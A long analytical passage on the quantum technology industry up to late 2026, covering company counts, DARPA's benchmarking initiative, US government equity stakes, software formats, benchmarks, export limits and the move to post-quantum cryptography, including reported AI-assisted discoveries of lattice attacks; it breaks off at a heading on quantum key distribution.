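More than 30 countries now have quantum policies of some kind, according to *Mapping the global quantum ecosystem* (2025), a study by the European Patent Office and the OECD. These policies have concentrated on research and development. They will have to go further, according to the study's foreword, because the field is still developing technology more than selling it.

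### 935 companies

*The landscape of quantum technology companies in 2026*, by Zeki Can Seskir, Orçun Koçak and Arsev Umur Aydinoglu, counts the companies that have grown up alongside these programmes. The researchers took names from 135 sources, such as directories, investors' portfolios and lists of university spin-outs, then screened 2,894 records and kept 1,792 companies. Of these, 1,092 began with a quantum focus. 935 of those are still active, 40 have merged or been acquired, and 117 have closed or appear inactive.

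An AI model, GPT-6 Astra, helped with the searches and proposed classifications, which Seskir reviewed. The count relies on public evidence that is uneven across countries and languages, and it assigns each company only one country and one main field. It also does not sort hardware companies by type of qubit, so it cannot show whether one type is crowding out the others.

Software is the largest field, with 250 of the 935 companies. Another 163 supply equipment such as refrigerators and control electronics, and 116 offer services such as consulting and training. Suppliers and service firms together make up almost a third of the total. Many of these companies can work with more than one kind of quantum computer, so they have less to lose than a hardware maker if a particular type of qubit fails.

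The mix varies by country:

| | Active companies | Largest fields |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 263 | Software 61, equipment suppliers 61 |
| United States | 189 | Software 53 |
| China | 100 | Hardware 37, communication 18, sensing 18 |
| Germany | 81 | Equipment suppliers 24 |
| Britain | 70 | Software 22 |

China now has twice as many computing hardware companies as communication companies, despite its early public emphasis on communication. This comparison does not account for company size, so it does not show where most of the money or staff are. Germany has many suppliers, which fits its long-established laser and optics industry and is another example of new work building on existing strengths.

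The biggest change in what the companies do is a move towards defence. Of the 1,092 companies, 8.0% were involved in defence in the earliest material the researchers could find for each, compared with 38.2% in their current or last recorded activities. Involvement in AI rose less, from 31.5% to 44.2%.

Some of the rise in defence work may come from better records. The early figure relies largely on archived websites, and a young company's website may not mention every market it has in mind. The researchers checked a sample of the current labels by hand and found 97% of the positive ones correct, but they did not check the historical labels this way. They count a company as doing defence work if it names a military use for its product, even if no military has bought it. Still, the increase is so large that missing web pages are unlikely to explain all of it.

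A single dominant military order could give one design a lead. Such an order is less likely because military interest in quantum technology covers navigation, sensing, communication and computing, and the 390 active companies involved in defence are spread across 42 countries.

### Did policy steer the industry?

In 26 of the 28 countries the study compared, at least one quantum company was older than the national policy. It found no qualifying company in the other two, Slovakia and Luxembourg. The policy dates mark the publication or launch of a strategy, which may come after years of public support, so the comparison does not show that companies led and governments followed. Britain's date is 2015, for instance, when its hubs were already operating. American agencies had been funding quantum research for more than 20 years before the US strategy of 2018, so few companies can have started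 before public funding, even if many started before a national strategy.

The study also compared the three years before each policy with the three years after it, in the 12 countries where both periods were complete. The number of new companies rose from 72 to 165. It rose from 26 to 57 in the United States, from 6 to 27 in Germany and from 4 to 22 in Britain. These three countries account for three-quarters of the increase. The number rose in eight countries, fell in two and stayed the same in two.

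Quantum companies were multiplying everywhere in those years, whether or not a country had a new strategy. If policy had made a large difference, we would expect countries to gain a greater share of the world's new companies after adopting a strategy. Only four of the 12 did, while six lost share and two stayed level. The rise in numbers is also statistically significant only with three-year periods, not with two-year ones.

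The range of fields that companies worked in widened by an average of 1.5 of the six fields per country. It should have narrowed if national strategies had pushed companies towards a few favoured technologies. Part of the increase is expected, because a larger group of companies will usually cover more fields, and the rest could be chance. So the data give some support to the idea that policy helped companies to start, but almost none to the idea that it decided what they would make. Policy could still have favoured one kind of qubit over another, which these figures would not show.

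The study gives better evidence that suppliers and services gather around an existing activity, as we would expect from Arthur's model. Of 124 service companies, 101 started in a country that already had a technical quantum company. A more detailed statistical model of this pattern gave unstable results, so the order of events is the main evidence.

The quantum industry shows no sign yet of the shake-out that usually follows a dominant design. A record 146 quantum companies started in 2025. Nearly a quarter of those founded between 2015 and 2019 have closed or gone quiet, but that is a normal failure rate for start-ups of their age. Fifteen other companies have left the field, including Qubrid, which advertised quantum computing services in 2023 and now sells access to AI chips.

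### How the type of company can narrow the options

A full-stack company can keep the interfaces between the layers of its machine private. An interface is the agreed way for two layers to exchange signals, such as the format in which measurement results pass from the chip to the decoder. If that format is secret, an outside firm with a better decoder cannot connect it, and a customer who wants that decoder has to buy a different machine. Rival suppliers then have fewer chances to improve individual layers.

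Private interfaces also make coordinated changes easier. British railways kept their small coal wagons because hundreds of owners would have had to change at once, whereas a company that owns every layer of its computer can redesign them all together without persuading anyone else. Google did something like this when it adapted its chips, error control and decoder to the surface code.

A full-stack developer bears the whole loss if it chooses the wrong qubit, according to the 2025 paper on open-source quantum computers. If the qubit fails, the electronics and software built around it lose much of their value too. Publishing the designs would let other firms reuse the layers that still worked, but those firms could include competitors.

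However, few companies make everything themselves. Quantinuum (2026), which builds complete trapped-ion computers, announced in September that the chipmaker GlobalFoundries would make its next ion traps and control electronics, and that Monarch Quantum would make its lasers and optical parts.

A factory that serves several kinds of qubit spreads its costs over all of them, which helps less popular designs survive. But a chip factory also gives its customers a process design kit, a set of rules and models describing what it can make. Engineers tend to work within the kit, and developers whose qubit needs an unusual material have to pay for a new process. The kit can therefore steer designs unintentionally.

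Relying on the same suppliers also means that a problem at one can delay several competing designs at once. In the foreword, António Campinos, the president of the European Patent Office, warns of rising dependence on "a few strategic suppliers". Hundreds of firms sell equipment for quantum technology, but only a handful may make any one part. The Finnish company Bluefors, for instance, is a leading maker of the refrigerators that superconducting and silicon qubits both need.

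Most suppliers also have other customers. *The landscape of quantum technology companies in 2026* lists 446 companies that moved into the field after they were founded, and 253 of them sell equipment or components. Such suppliers can survive the failure of one kind of qubit and use their skills on the next.

### Investors, listings and takeovers

Investors can tie a company to its hardware approach more firmly than its engineers do. People who buy shares in a maker of trapped-ion computers are investing in trapped ions as well as in the company. Changing approach would mean admitting that the original plan had failed, writing off equipment and probably raising new money at a lower share price. Managers have reason to put that off, as Joseph Logue did when he won two more years for IBM's Josephson computer project.

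Investors as a group have not settled on one approach. On 16 October 2026, *The landscape of quantum technology companies in 2026* counted 11 listed quantum companies worth more than $500 million. The two most valuable, IonQ at $13.4 billion and Quantinuum at $9.6 billion, both build trapped-ion machines. The other nine include makers of superconducting, neutral-atom and photonic computers, and two Chinese firms that specialise in communication and in scientific instruments. PsiQuantum, a private company that uses photons, was worth $7 billion when it raised money in September 2025. These values exclude the superconducting work of IBM and Google, which fund it from their other businesses.

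Six of the 11 companies began trading in 2026. Under its announced terms, Quantinuum, one of the six, sold 28 million shares in June at $60 each, raising about $1.7 billion before costs. By October all six were worth less than at the end of their first day of trading. If share prices stay low, companies that could pursue several approaches will find it harder to pay for more than one.

European companies have attracted less investment. The two European firms among the 11, IQM of Finland and Pasqal of France, were worth $3 billion together, less than a quarter of IonQ's value. A country can also pay for a company's early research before a foreign firm buys the company. In 2025 IonQ bought Oxford Ionics, which physicists from Oxford's ion-trap group had founded, for about $1.1 billion, mostly in IonQ's own shares. Both firms used trapped ions, so the purchase did not reduce the number of approaches.

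The largest purchase of 2026 could have more effect on other companies' options. In October, Intel agreed to buy the Israeli software company Classiq for about $1.9 billion, plus up to $350 million if Classiq meets certain targets. Intel expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Classiq's software turns a description of a calculation into a sequence of gates and works with many makers' machines. Intel has been developing silicon qubits, and if it came to favour its own hardware, users of other machines would lose a neutral supplier. Intel would also lose those users' business, and it would gain little for now because it has only a few qubits of its own.

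### DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

DARPA, the US defence research agency, is paying many rival companies to show whether their designs would work. It began the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in July 2024 and asks whether anyone can build a "utility-scale" quantum computer by 2033, meaning one whose results are worth more than it costs. DARPA describes three stages:

| Stage | What the company must do | Maximum award |
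|---|---|---|
| A, six months | Describe a complete machine and a plausible way to build it soon | $1 million |
| B, one year | Produce a research plan, list its risks and say which prototypes would reduce them | $15 million |
| C | Work with a government team that checks whether the machine can be built and run as designed | $300 million |

Nearly 20 companies entered the first stage in April 2025, according to DARPA (2025). That November, DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) named 11 for the second. Four of the 11 moved to the final stage in October 2026, joining Microsoft and PsiQuantum, which had come through an earlier pilot programme. By then DARPA had assessed more than 20 organisations. Fifteen were active on 8 October:

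| Approach | Stage C | Stage B | Stage A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting circuits | IBM | Nord Quantique | Google |
| Trapped ions | IonQ | Quantinuum | |
| Neutral atoms | Atom Computing | QuEra | |
| Photons | PsiQuantum | Xanadu | Quandela, combined with spins |
| Silicon spins | Diraq | Photonic, Quantum Motion, Silicon Quantum Computing | |
| Topological qubits | Microsoft | | |

The final stage contains one company for each of the six leading approaches. The table does not rank the companies, because DARPA leaves out any that have finished one stage and are waiting for a contract for the next, and because companies entered at different times. Google, for example, joined in September 2025, after most of the others.

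DARPA judges the value and cost of the whole machine rather than using a checklist of parts like the one that shaped the American roadmap of 2002–04, so in principle it treats all designs alike. In practice it favours error-corrected machines, because first-stage companies had to describe a "fault-tolerant" computer. D-Wave's quantum annealers, which compute by slowly changing a physical system, do not fit that description, and D-Wave is not among the 15.

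DARPA spends little on each design at first and much more on those that look promising. In Cowan's terms, it plays several slot machines at once instead of staying with the first to pay out. Learning about all the designs together reduces the risk of dropping a good one because of a few early failures. The test is still biased, however, because its 2033 deadline rules out a design that would take until 2040 but would then be much better, like technology B in Arthur's second example.

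DARPA says it is more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, because different designs face different obstacles. For example, if six designs each had an 11% chance and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.89⁶, or about 50%. If they all depended on solving the same problem, it would stay at 11%. The real figure lies between the two, since several designs share suppliers and all of them need better error correction. Micah Stoutimore, who manages the programme, sounded more confident in October: "We increasingly expect that someone will build a utility-scale quantum computer by 2033" (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*).

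The programme comes close to David's advice to keep options open and improve the information on which people choose. But DARPA promises to give its results to other parts of the US government, not to the public. Outsiders learn mainly which companies have advanced, and investors may treat advancement as an endorsement.

Companies are also helping their rivals within the programme. Microsoft, whose own topological design is in the final stage, is to supply Atom Computing with error-correcting codes and help with algorithms. This work lets Microsoft benefit if Atom Computing's neutral-atom approach succeeds instead.

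DARPA says it does not aim to narrow the field. In March 2026 it reopened the first stage and said it was especially interested in "distinct approaches that have not yet been evaluated".

### Governments as shareholders

The US Department of Commerce went further in 2026 and became a shareholder. In May it signed letters of intent with nine companies for $2.013 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* (2026) describes a portfolio covering several hardware approaches, and the money divides as follows:

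| Approach | Companies | Planned award |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting circuits | IBM, D-Wave, Rigetti | $1,200 million |
| Several approaches | GlobalFoundries | $375 million |
| Neutral atoms | Atom Computing, Infleqtion | $200 million |
| Trapped ions | Quantinuum | $100 million |
| Photons | PsiQuantum | $100 million |
| Silicon spins | Diraq | $38 million |

About 60% of the money is for superconducting circuits. Most of that is a single $1 billion award to IBM for Anderon, a new company that will make superconducting wafers for IBM and other firms. IBM has said it will add $1 billion of its own, according to PC Gamer's *The US government is pumping $2,000,000,000 in CHIPS and Science Act money*.

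Anderon is the clearest case so far of public money creating the conditions for lock-in. The owners of a factory that makes one kind of wafer cannot easily recover their investment, and each order teaches the staff something that benefits the next customer with a similar design. GlobalFoundries, by contrast, is to serve superconducting, trapped-ion, photonic, topological and silicon-spin machines. Neutral atoms are not on its list, but this may matter little because the qubits themselves are atoms held by lasers and don't have to be made in a factory.

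The government took a minority, non-controlling stake in each company as a condition of the money. On 8 September it signed final awards worth up to $775 million in total with GlobalFoundries, Rigetti, D-Wave, PsiQuantum and Quantinuum (Hsiao, 2026, *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*). IBM (2026) announced Anderon's final agreement on 16 September. Neither announcement included Atom Computing, Infleqtion or Diraq, which are due $238 million between them.

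The terms favour the government. Ivezic (2026), in *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity*, found that D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum each gave the government shares worth the full $100 million on signing, but will receive about half of the cash only if they reach milestones. The government's stakes are small: at Quantinuum's October valuation, $100 million would buy about 1% of the company, and the stake in GlobalFoundries is also 1%.

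The milestones probably matter more than the shares for the choice of technology, because each award pays for particular problems within the approach a company already uses. According to Quantum Computing Report, D-Wave's award covers a 100,000-qubit annealing machine, which computes by slow change, and a gate-based processor with 10,000 physical qubits and 100 logical ones. The gate-based design would use 100 physical qubits per logical qubit, a tenth of the standard surface-code estimate at an error rate of 0.1%. A company that dropped its approach halfway would presumably risk losing the rest of its award. The awards therefore keep several approaches going, but they also discourage each company from changing its own.

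Other governments had bought into the industry earlier. In April 2024 Australia and its state of Queensland agreed to put A$940 million into PsiQuantum through shares, grants and loans, on condition that it build its first large computer in Brisbane. The deal committed far more money to a single approach than any of the American awards except IBM's. In China, state investors own parts of several quantum companies. In August 2026 Hunan province's state-asset regulator announced the stock market listing of CIQTEK, a maker of quantum instruments, as a success for one of its investment funds.

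The US government took about 10% of Intel in August 2025, before Electronics360's *The US government is now a quantum VC* (2026) called direct government stakes in technology companies new to the United States. The article notes that France and Germany have also taken such stakes.

A shareholding could give a government a reason to protect a company after its technology has fallen behind. Small stakes in nine rivals give it less reason to do so than a large stake in one. The government can also sell its shares. In September it registered 7.1 million D-Wave shares for possible resale, and D-Wave's share price fell 3.8% before the market opened (Prior 2026, Foreign Policy Journal).

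## 2016–2026: early standards in software, measurement and encryption

Investors and governments influence which quantum machines companies build, while standards determine what different firms' products must have in common. Some standards are much harder to abandon than others. A programmer can rewrite a small quantum program in another language in days. A laboratory that changes its performance measure can no longer compare new results with old ones. An organisation that changes its encryption must update its own devices and make sure everyone it communicates with can update theirs.

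### Software: Qiskit and the formats beneath it

Most quantum programmers write in Python with a software kit that turns their instructions into a circuit, or list of gates. A compiler then rewrites the circuit using the gates that a particular machine can run. Programmers need a shared format to move circuits between tools, and the most common is OpenQASM, which IBM published in 2017. In OpenQASM, the line `cx q[0], q[1];` flips qubit 1 if qubit 0 is 1.

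IBM's kit, Qiskit, has the most users. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of Quantum Software Repositories* (2025) counted 8,561 public projects that use it and found that few developers work across several kits. On the programming forum Stack Overflow, Qiskit appears in 31% of posts about quantum computing and Microsoft's Q# in 14%, according to *Empirical Investigation of Quantum Computing Toolchains and Algorithms* (2026). These shares are a rough guide to use, since confusing tools also attract questions. The same study suggests that Qiskit leads partly because it is the main way to reach IBM's machines online.

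Training then helps keep people on the software kit they learned. *Navigating the Socio-Technical Complexity Challenge in Quantum Software Ecosystems* calls this accumulated skill a major source of irreversibility, because expertise becomes tied to the tool. David made much the same point about typists. But a Qiskit programmer who switches to Google's kit, Cirq, keeps most of what was hard to learn, such as how gates and algorithms work, and mainly has to learn new commands. The programmer can also install both kits on one laptop.

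Newcomers are still arriving, and some are trying smaller tools. In Unitary Foundation's *2025 Quantum Open Source Software Survey Results* (2025), a third of respondents were aged 21 to 25. The share who used or planned to use a compiler called UCC rose from 2% to 10% in a year. IBM keeps revising Qiskit, so its users also have to keep relearning it. Security support for version 1.4 ended in March 2026, according to The Quantum Insider's *Top Quantum Programming Languages and Frameworks in 2026* (2026).

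OpenQASM's main rival is QIR, a format that Microsoft proposed. According to *A Dynamic Intermediate Representation for Hybrid Quantum-Classical Programs* (2026), OpenQASM describes gates well, but even version 3 has limited means of expressing ordinary calculations. QIR handles those calculations easily because it builds on LLVM, a widely used foundation for ordinary compilers. But it treats each gate as a call to a function whose contents the compiler can't inspect, which makes it harder to optimize the quantum and ordinary parts of a program together. Programmers can translate between the two formats, and *Efficient Transpilation of OpenQASM 3.0 Dynamic Circuits to CUDA-Q* (2026) presents a tool that turns OpenQASM 3 programs into code that meets the QIR standard.

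### What translation loses

Translators between formats do the same job as Spain's adjustable train wheels, but they have a drawback. *When Equivalent Quantum Circuits Lose Synthesis Choices* (Ye, Liang and Khan, 2026) measured it by passing circuits through several formats. One was a ten-qubit quantum Fourier transform, an operation that many algorithms use, for a machine whose qubits sit in a row. Qiskit's default method needed 150 two-qubit gates, and a method designed for rows needed 135.

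They then saved the circuit as OpenQASM 3 and loaded it back into Qiskit. The circuit still computed the correct result, but Qiskit no longer recognized its "qft" gate. It therefore did not use the better method they had requested, and went back to 150 gates without giving a warning. The same thing happened in all 360 cases they tested this way. At an error rate of 0.1% per gate, the 15 extra gates lower the chance of an error-free run only from about 87% to 86%. The effect was larger for other circuits, such as an eight-qubit search circuit that had 37% more two-qubit gates after passing through OpenQASM 2.

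Ye and colleagues also built a program that records the high-level operation before translation and restores it afterwards if it still matches the circuit. It worked in all 830 of their recovery runs, and checking typically took under a second, so the loss is a nuisance that better software can remove.

Translation errors are more serious when they change the answer. In *N×M-Version Programming for Quantum Software*, Ramalho, de Souza and colleagues (2026) ran the same algorithms through several kits and machines and compared the results. They found three faults, two of which produced wrong answers without any error message. In one of these, a cloud service had altered the circuit, and its provider has since fixed the problem.

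Ramalho and colleagues used OpenQASM 2 to connect the kits because all their tools could handle it. Support for reading version 3 is still patchy. In one test, Qiskit's own experimental reader accepted 2 of 11 programs. Version 2 therefore remains the de facto standard even though version 3 can express more, but better readers for version 3 would be enough to displace it.

The practice of describing every computation as a circuit of gates may be harder to change than the dominance of any one software kit. Annealing machines compute by gradual change instead of gates, and some neutral-atom machines have their own programming tools. The Eclipse Foundation, which manages open-source projects, announced in August that it is helping to turn a kit called Qrisp into a European one that covers both gates and annealing (Eclipse Foundation, 2026).

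### Nvidia's link to quantum processors

Error correction depends on a fast decoder. In October 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia introduced NVQLink, a design for connecting its graphics chips to quantum processors. The Quantum Insider's *NVIDIA Launches NVQLink to Bridge Quantum and Classical Supercomputing* (2025) lists 17 makers of quantum hardware, five makers of control equipment and nine American national laboratories among the participants.

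NVIDIA gives the link's delay as less than four microseconds. A superconducting chip like Google's could complete three or four error-correction cycles before an answer came back. The chip can keep checking for errors in the meantime, but some logical gates have to wait for the answer. The delay would matter little for trapped ions, whose gates are far slower. Rehman (2026) reported on 2 December 2026, in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*, that Quantinuum had used the link to correct errors during a logical computation on Helios, its trapped-ion machine.

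Because NVQLink works with many kinds of qubit, it makes the choice of qubit less binding, but it could also make the whole field depend on Nvidia. The company publishes the code of CUDA-Q, its quantum software platform, and calls NVQLink an open design, but its own chips sit at one end of the link. In September 2026 it extended CUDA-Q so that researchers can model different error-correction codes and machines before building them (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia expands CUDA-Q platform to support fault-tolerant quantum processors*). Each laboratory that writes its decoder for CUDA-Q adds to the code that later laboratories can reuse.

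IBM, which has its own software and machines, agreed in November to connect its quantum computers to Nvidia systems, according to Nvidia. But in 2025 IBM had already run one of its decoders on reprogrammable chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. As long as decoders run well on several makers' chips, a laboratory can leave NVQLink by buying new electronics and doing some reprogramming.

### Quantum volume and its successors

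In the late 2010s IBM proposed a single score for comparing quantum computers, called quantum volume. Testers run random circuits with as many layers of gates as there are qubits. Each layer pairs the qubits at random and applies a random two-qubit operation to each pair. An ordinary computer calculates which half of the possible outputs is more likely. A perfect machine would produce one of those outputs about 85% of the time, and pure noise would do so 50% of the time. A machine passes if it does so more than two-thirds of the time. If the largest circuit it passes has n qubits, its quantum volume is 2ⁿ.

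Suppose a fraction f of runs finish without an error and the rest give noise. To pass, the machine needs

0.85f + 0.5(1 − f) > 2/3

so f has to be at least about 48%. Each random operation takes up to three basic two-qubit gates, so a circuit of n qubits has about 1.5n² of them. If any qubit can interact with any other, an error rate of 0.5% allows n = 9, a quantum volume of 512, and an error rate of 0.1% allows n = 22, a quantum volume of about 4 million. Extra qubits beyond n add nothing to the score. Machines that connect only neighbours do worse, because they need more gates to bring distant pairs together.

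Computers with accurate gates and flexible connections between qubits score well on the quantum volume test, which suits trapped ions. Quantinuum reported a quantum volume of 2²⁵, about 34 million, in 2025. By then IBM had shifted its emphasis to other measures, adding one for speed in 2021 and one for the average gate error along a chain of 100 qubits in 2023. IBM also had a technical reason to move away from quantum volume, since an ordinary computer has to simulate each test circuit, which becomes impossible at around 50 qubits.

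IonQ promoted its own measure, "algorithmic qubits", and Quantinuum objected in 2024 that companies could raise that score with statistical corrections that would not help on larger problems. Both firms build trapped-ion machines, so the dispute was commercial as well as scientific. A newer benchmark, QUOPS, comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. Nvidia added it to CUDA-Q in September 2026 for comparing different kinds of hardware, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达扩展CUDA-Q平台，推出量子容错计算编排层*.

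Companies have given up benchmarks easily because nobody builds a machine around a score alone. Benchmarks matter more when money depends on them, as it did on the American roadmap's marks for two-qubit gates in 2004.

### Should committees standardise early?

Formal standards last longer because buyers can write them into contracts and governments can write them into law. ISO and IEC formed a joint committee on quantum technologies in 2024, a year after the European bodies CEN and CENELEC set up their own. ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, has worked on quantum key distribution since 2008. Much of the work so far concerns vocabulary and test methods. For example, ISO and IEC published a list of quantum computing terms in 2024.

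A programme manager at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, writing in TechRadar, argues that work on standards should start now because, without agreed terms and trusted tests, investors and customers cannot tell which products work, and makers cannot rely on suppliers' parts. The laboratory's business is measurement, so it has an interest in this argument, but the comparison with graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, is a good one. In 2018 Kauling and colleagues tested material from 60 producers and found that most of it contained less than 10% graphene. An agreed test would have protected buyers without prescribing how producers made the material.

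The article also acknowledges the usual objection, the "risk of locking-in today's best guess before the science is settled". The size of that risk depends on what the committee standardises. A definition of "logical qubit" leaves engineers free to build one however they like. A standard for the connection between a chip and its control electronics would be more useful to suppliers, but it would also favour the type of qubit the committee had in mind. It would be better to agree on definitions and tests early, and to standardise connections only after several kinds of machine have used them.

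Committees can revise a standard, and ISO reviews each of its standards at least every five years, but contracts and factories may still depend on the old version. Competing committees could also produce regional standards, as the early railways did. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (2025), by ETSI board member Ferrazzini, treats fragmentation as one of the main risks for quantum diplomacy.

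### Export limits written in qubits and error rates

Governments have already turned two measures of performance into law. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exporting quantum computers above these thresholds:

| Working physical qubits | Licence needed if the two-qubit error rate is |
|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.01% or lower |
| 100–199 | 0.1% or lower |
| 200–349 | 0.2% or lower |
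| 350–499 | 0.3% or lower |
| 500–699 | 0.4% or lower |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% or lower |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% or lower |
| 2,000 or more | At any level |

Britain, Canada and several EU countries adopted similar limits the same year. The American rule covers gate-based machines and exempts annealers.

Thresholds like these can give a company planning a machine near the limit a reason to stop just short of it. Helios has 98 qubits and a two-qubit error rate of about 0.08%, so it falls outside the rule as written in 2024, but two more qubits of the same quality would bring it inside. The rule also counts physical qubits, although a better error-correcting code can make the same number of physical qubits much more powerful.

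A government can quickly change a number in an export rule, but the rule's effects can outlast it. In the 1990s the United States allowed companies to export software only with weak encryption. Web software continued to support the weak keys after the restriction ended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using them.

### The contest to replace today's encryption

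Public-key encryption lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. Digital signatures, which rest on similar mathematics, prove who sent a message. Shor's algorithm, run on a large enough quantum computer, would break the forms of both that the internet has relied on. Encrypted messages are already at risk, because a spy can record them now and decrypt them once such a computer exists. Ferrazzini cites estimates that this decryption could become possible around 2035.

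In 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public contest for post-quantum replacements, which run on ordinary computers. Researchers submitted 82 schemes, and NIST and outside experts spent years trying to break them. This kept options open while evidence was coming in quickly, as David had recommended.

Two failures in 2022 showed why the wait was worthwhile. In February Ward Beullens, then at IBM, broke Rainbow, one of three finalists for signatures, at its lowest security level in a weekend on a laptop. In July NIST kept another scheme, SIKE, in the contest for further study. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, recovered one of its keys in about an hour on a single processor core. Both attacks ran on ordinary computers. If either scheme had already been in use, its users would have had to replace it quickly.

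NIST chose four schemes in July 2022 and published standards for three of them in August 2024. In March 2025 it added HQC as a backup. The table lists sizes in bytes at the middle of three security levels, except for FN-DSA, which has no middle level.

| Scheme | Use | Mathematical basis | Public key | Encrypted key or signature | NIST's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-768 | Agreeing keys | Structured lattices | 1,184 | 1,088 | Standard, 2024 |
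| ML-DSA-65 | Signatures | Structured lattices | 1,952 | 3,309 | Standard, 2024 |
| SLH-DSA-192s | Signatures | Hash functions | 48 | 16,224 | Standard, 2024 |
| FN-DSA-1024 | Signatures | Structured lattices | 1,793 | 1,280 | Chosen in 2022 |
| HQC-192 | Agreeing keys | Error-correcting codes | About 4,500 | About 9,000 | Backup, chosen in 2025 |

On the web, ML-KEM is replacing X25519, an elliptic-curve method with 32-byte public keys. To agree a key, two computers exchange 64 bytes with X25519 and 2,272 with ML-KEM-768, according to *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025) by Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites.

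### Why most of the choices rest on one kind of mathematics

Three of the five schemes use structured lattices because these keep messages fairly short and computation fast. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. The underlying puzzle is a set of equations with small errors added:

b = As + e (mod q)

The table of numbers A and the list b are public. The list s is secret, e is a list of small random errors, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. School algebra would give s if there were no errors, but nobody knows a practical way to find s with the errors included and hundreds of unknowns.

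In ML-KEM-768, q is 3,329 and b has 768 numbers. Each number takes 12 bits, so b takes 1,152 bytes. Another 32 bytes let the other computer generate A, which brings the key to 1,184 bytes. The table A consists of nine blocks of 256 rows and 256 columns, and a single row of a block determines the other rows in that block. This pattern, the "structure", lets one list of 768 numbers protect a whole message. FrodoKEM, which uses lattices without such a pattern, needs eight lists of 976 numbers and has a public key of 15,632 bytes at the same security level.

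NIST chose lattice-based encryption largely on merit, but the mathematical structure that makes it efficient might also help an attacker. NIST selected HQC as a backup because it rests on different mathematics, even though two computers using HQC exchange about six times as much data as they would with lattice-based encryption.

### What AI systems found in 2026

AI systems have started to test these schemes too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme. In May, NIST had advanced HAWK to the third round of a further contest for signatures. It was the only lattice-based scheme of the nine in that round, according to The Hacker News (2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it, according to *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026). Nobody had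 to replace anything because HAWK was not yet in use.

On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems, including versions of the one behind the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 specialists include several who had access to the papers from 16 November, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking today's standards this way would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes an MIT cryptographer who said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth".

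The discovery matters because making keys longer would now add much less protection than cryptographers had expected. They had thought that the work of breaking such a scheme rose exponentially with its size n, for example as 2ⁿ, so that doubling the size squared the work. The new algorithm's work grows "quasi-polynomially", for example as 2 raised to the power (log₂ n)². With that formula, going from n = 256 to n = 512 raises the work from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, where exponential growth would raise it from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². The real algorithm needs far more work at today's sizes than this formula suggests.

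CIRG expects the attack to improve further but does not know whether it will ever threaten the standards in practice. The other papers strengthened the case for lattices without structure, so the finding casts doubt specifically on the structure that made ML-KEM small. CIRG still advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer would break their current encryption. It also wants NIST to standardise more varied schemes "even at some cost in efficiency".

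### Migration dates and designing for replacement

Official timetables give organisations about a decade to move to post-quantum cryptography. NIST's draft plan of November 2024 would discourage the most common key strengths of the old public-key methods after 2030 and ban all use of those methods after 2035. Britain's cyber security agency wants the most important systems moved by 2031 and everything by 2035. Under the EU's plan, member states should start by the end of 2026 and protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030. The NSA generally requires new equipment for classified and military networks to support its approved post-quantum algorithms from January 2027.

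Those dates are starting to look late. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators of its most sensitive networks to speed up at once. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses. The companies said these do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but did not name the affected algorithms.

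On 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one common type of elliptic-curve key used by certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. Cloudflare has moved its target for full post-quantum protection from 2029 to 2027.

Cloudflare first offered post-quantum key agreement in 2022, and by 2025 this protected over 35% of Cloudflare's human web traffic. The web can change this quickly because a few firms control much of the software at both ends of each connection. Cars, smart cards and industrial controllers will be harder to change, as Britain's coal wagons were, because many of these devices have algorithms or keys built into chips that nobody can update remotely.

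"Crypto-agility" means designing systems so that their owners can replace one algorithm without rebuilding the rest. Programmers avoid writing an algorithm's name or key size into every part of a program, and two computers agree at the start of a connection on a method they both support. Owners also need a list of where they use each algorithm. Control Institute's *Post-Quantum Crypto* advises them to rehearse a replacement, since many organisations know which algorithms they run but not how quickly they could change one.

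Agility makes it easier to switch methods, but a system that accepts many methods may still accept an old, broken one, as happened with the weak export keys. Its owners must remove old methods as well as add new ones.

Many websites now use a hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768, so an attacker must break both. X25519 adds only 64 bytes to ML-KEM's 2,272. If someone finds a flaw in ML-KEM that an ordinary computer can exploit, X25519 still protects the connection. Once a large quantum computer exists, however, X25519 will no longer help, and the connection's security will depend on ML-KEM alone. A hybrid of ML-KEM and HQC would give longer protection but require sending much more data.

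### Quantum key distribution

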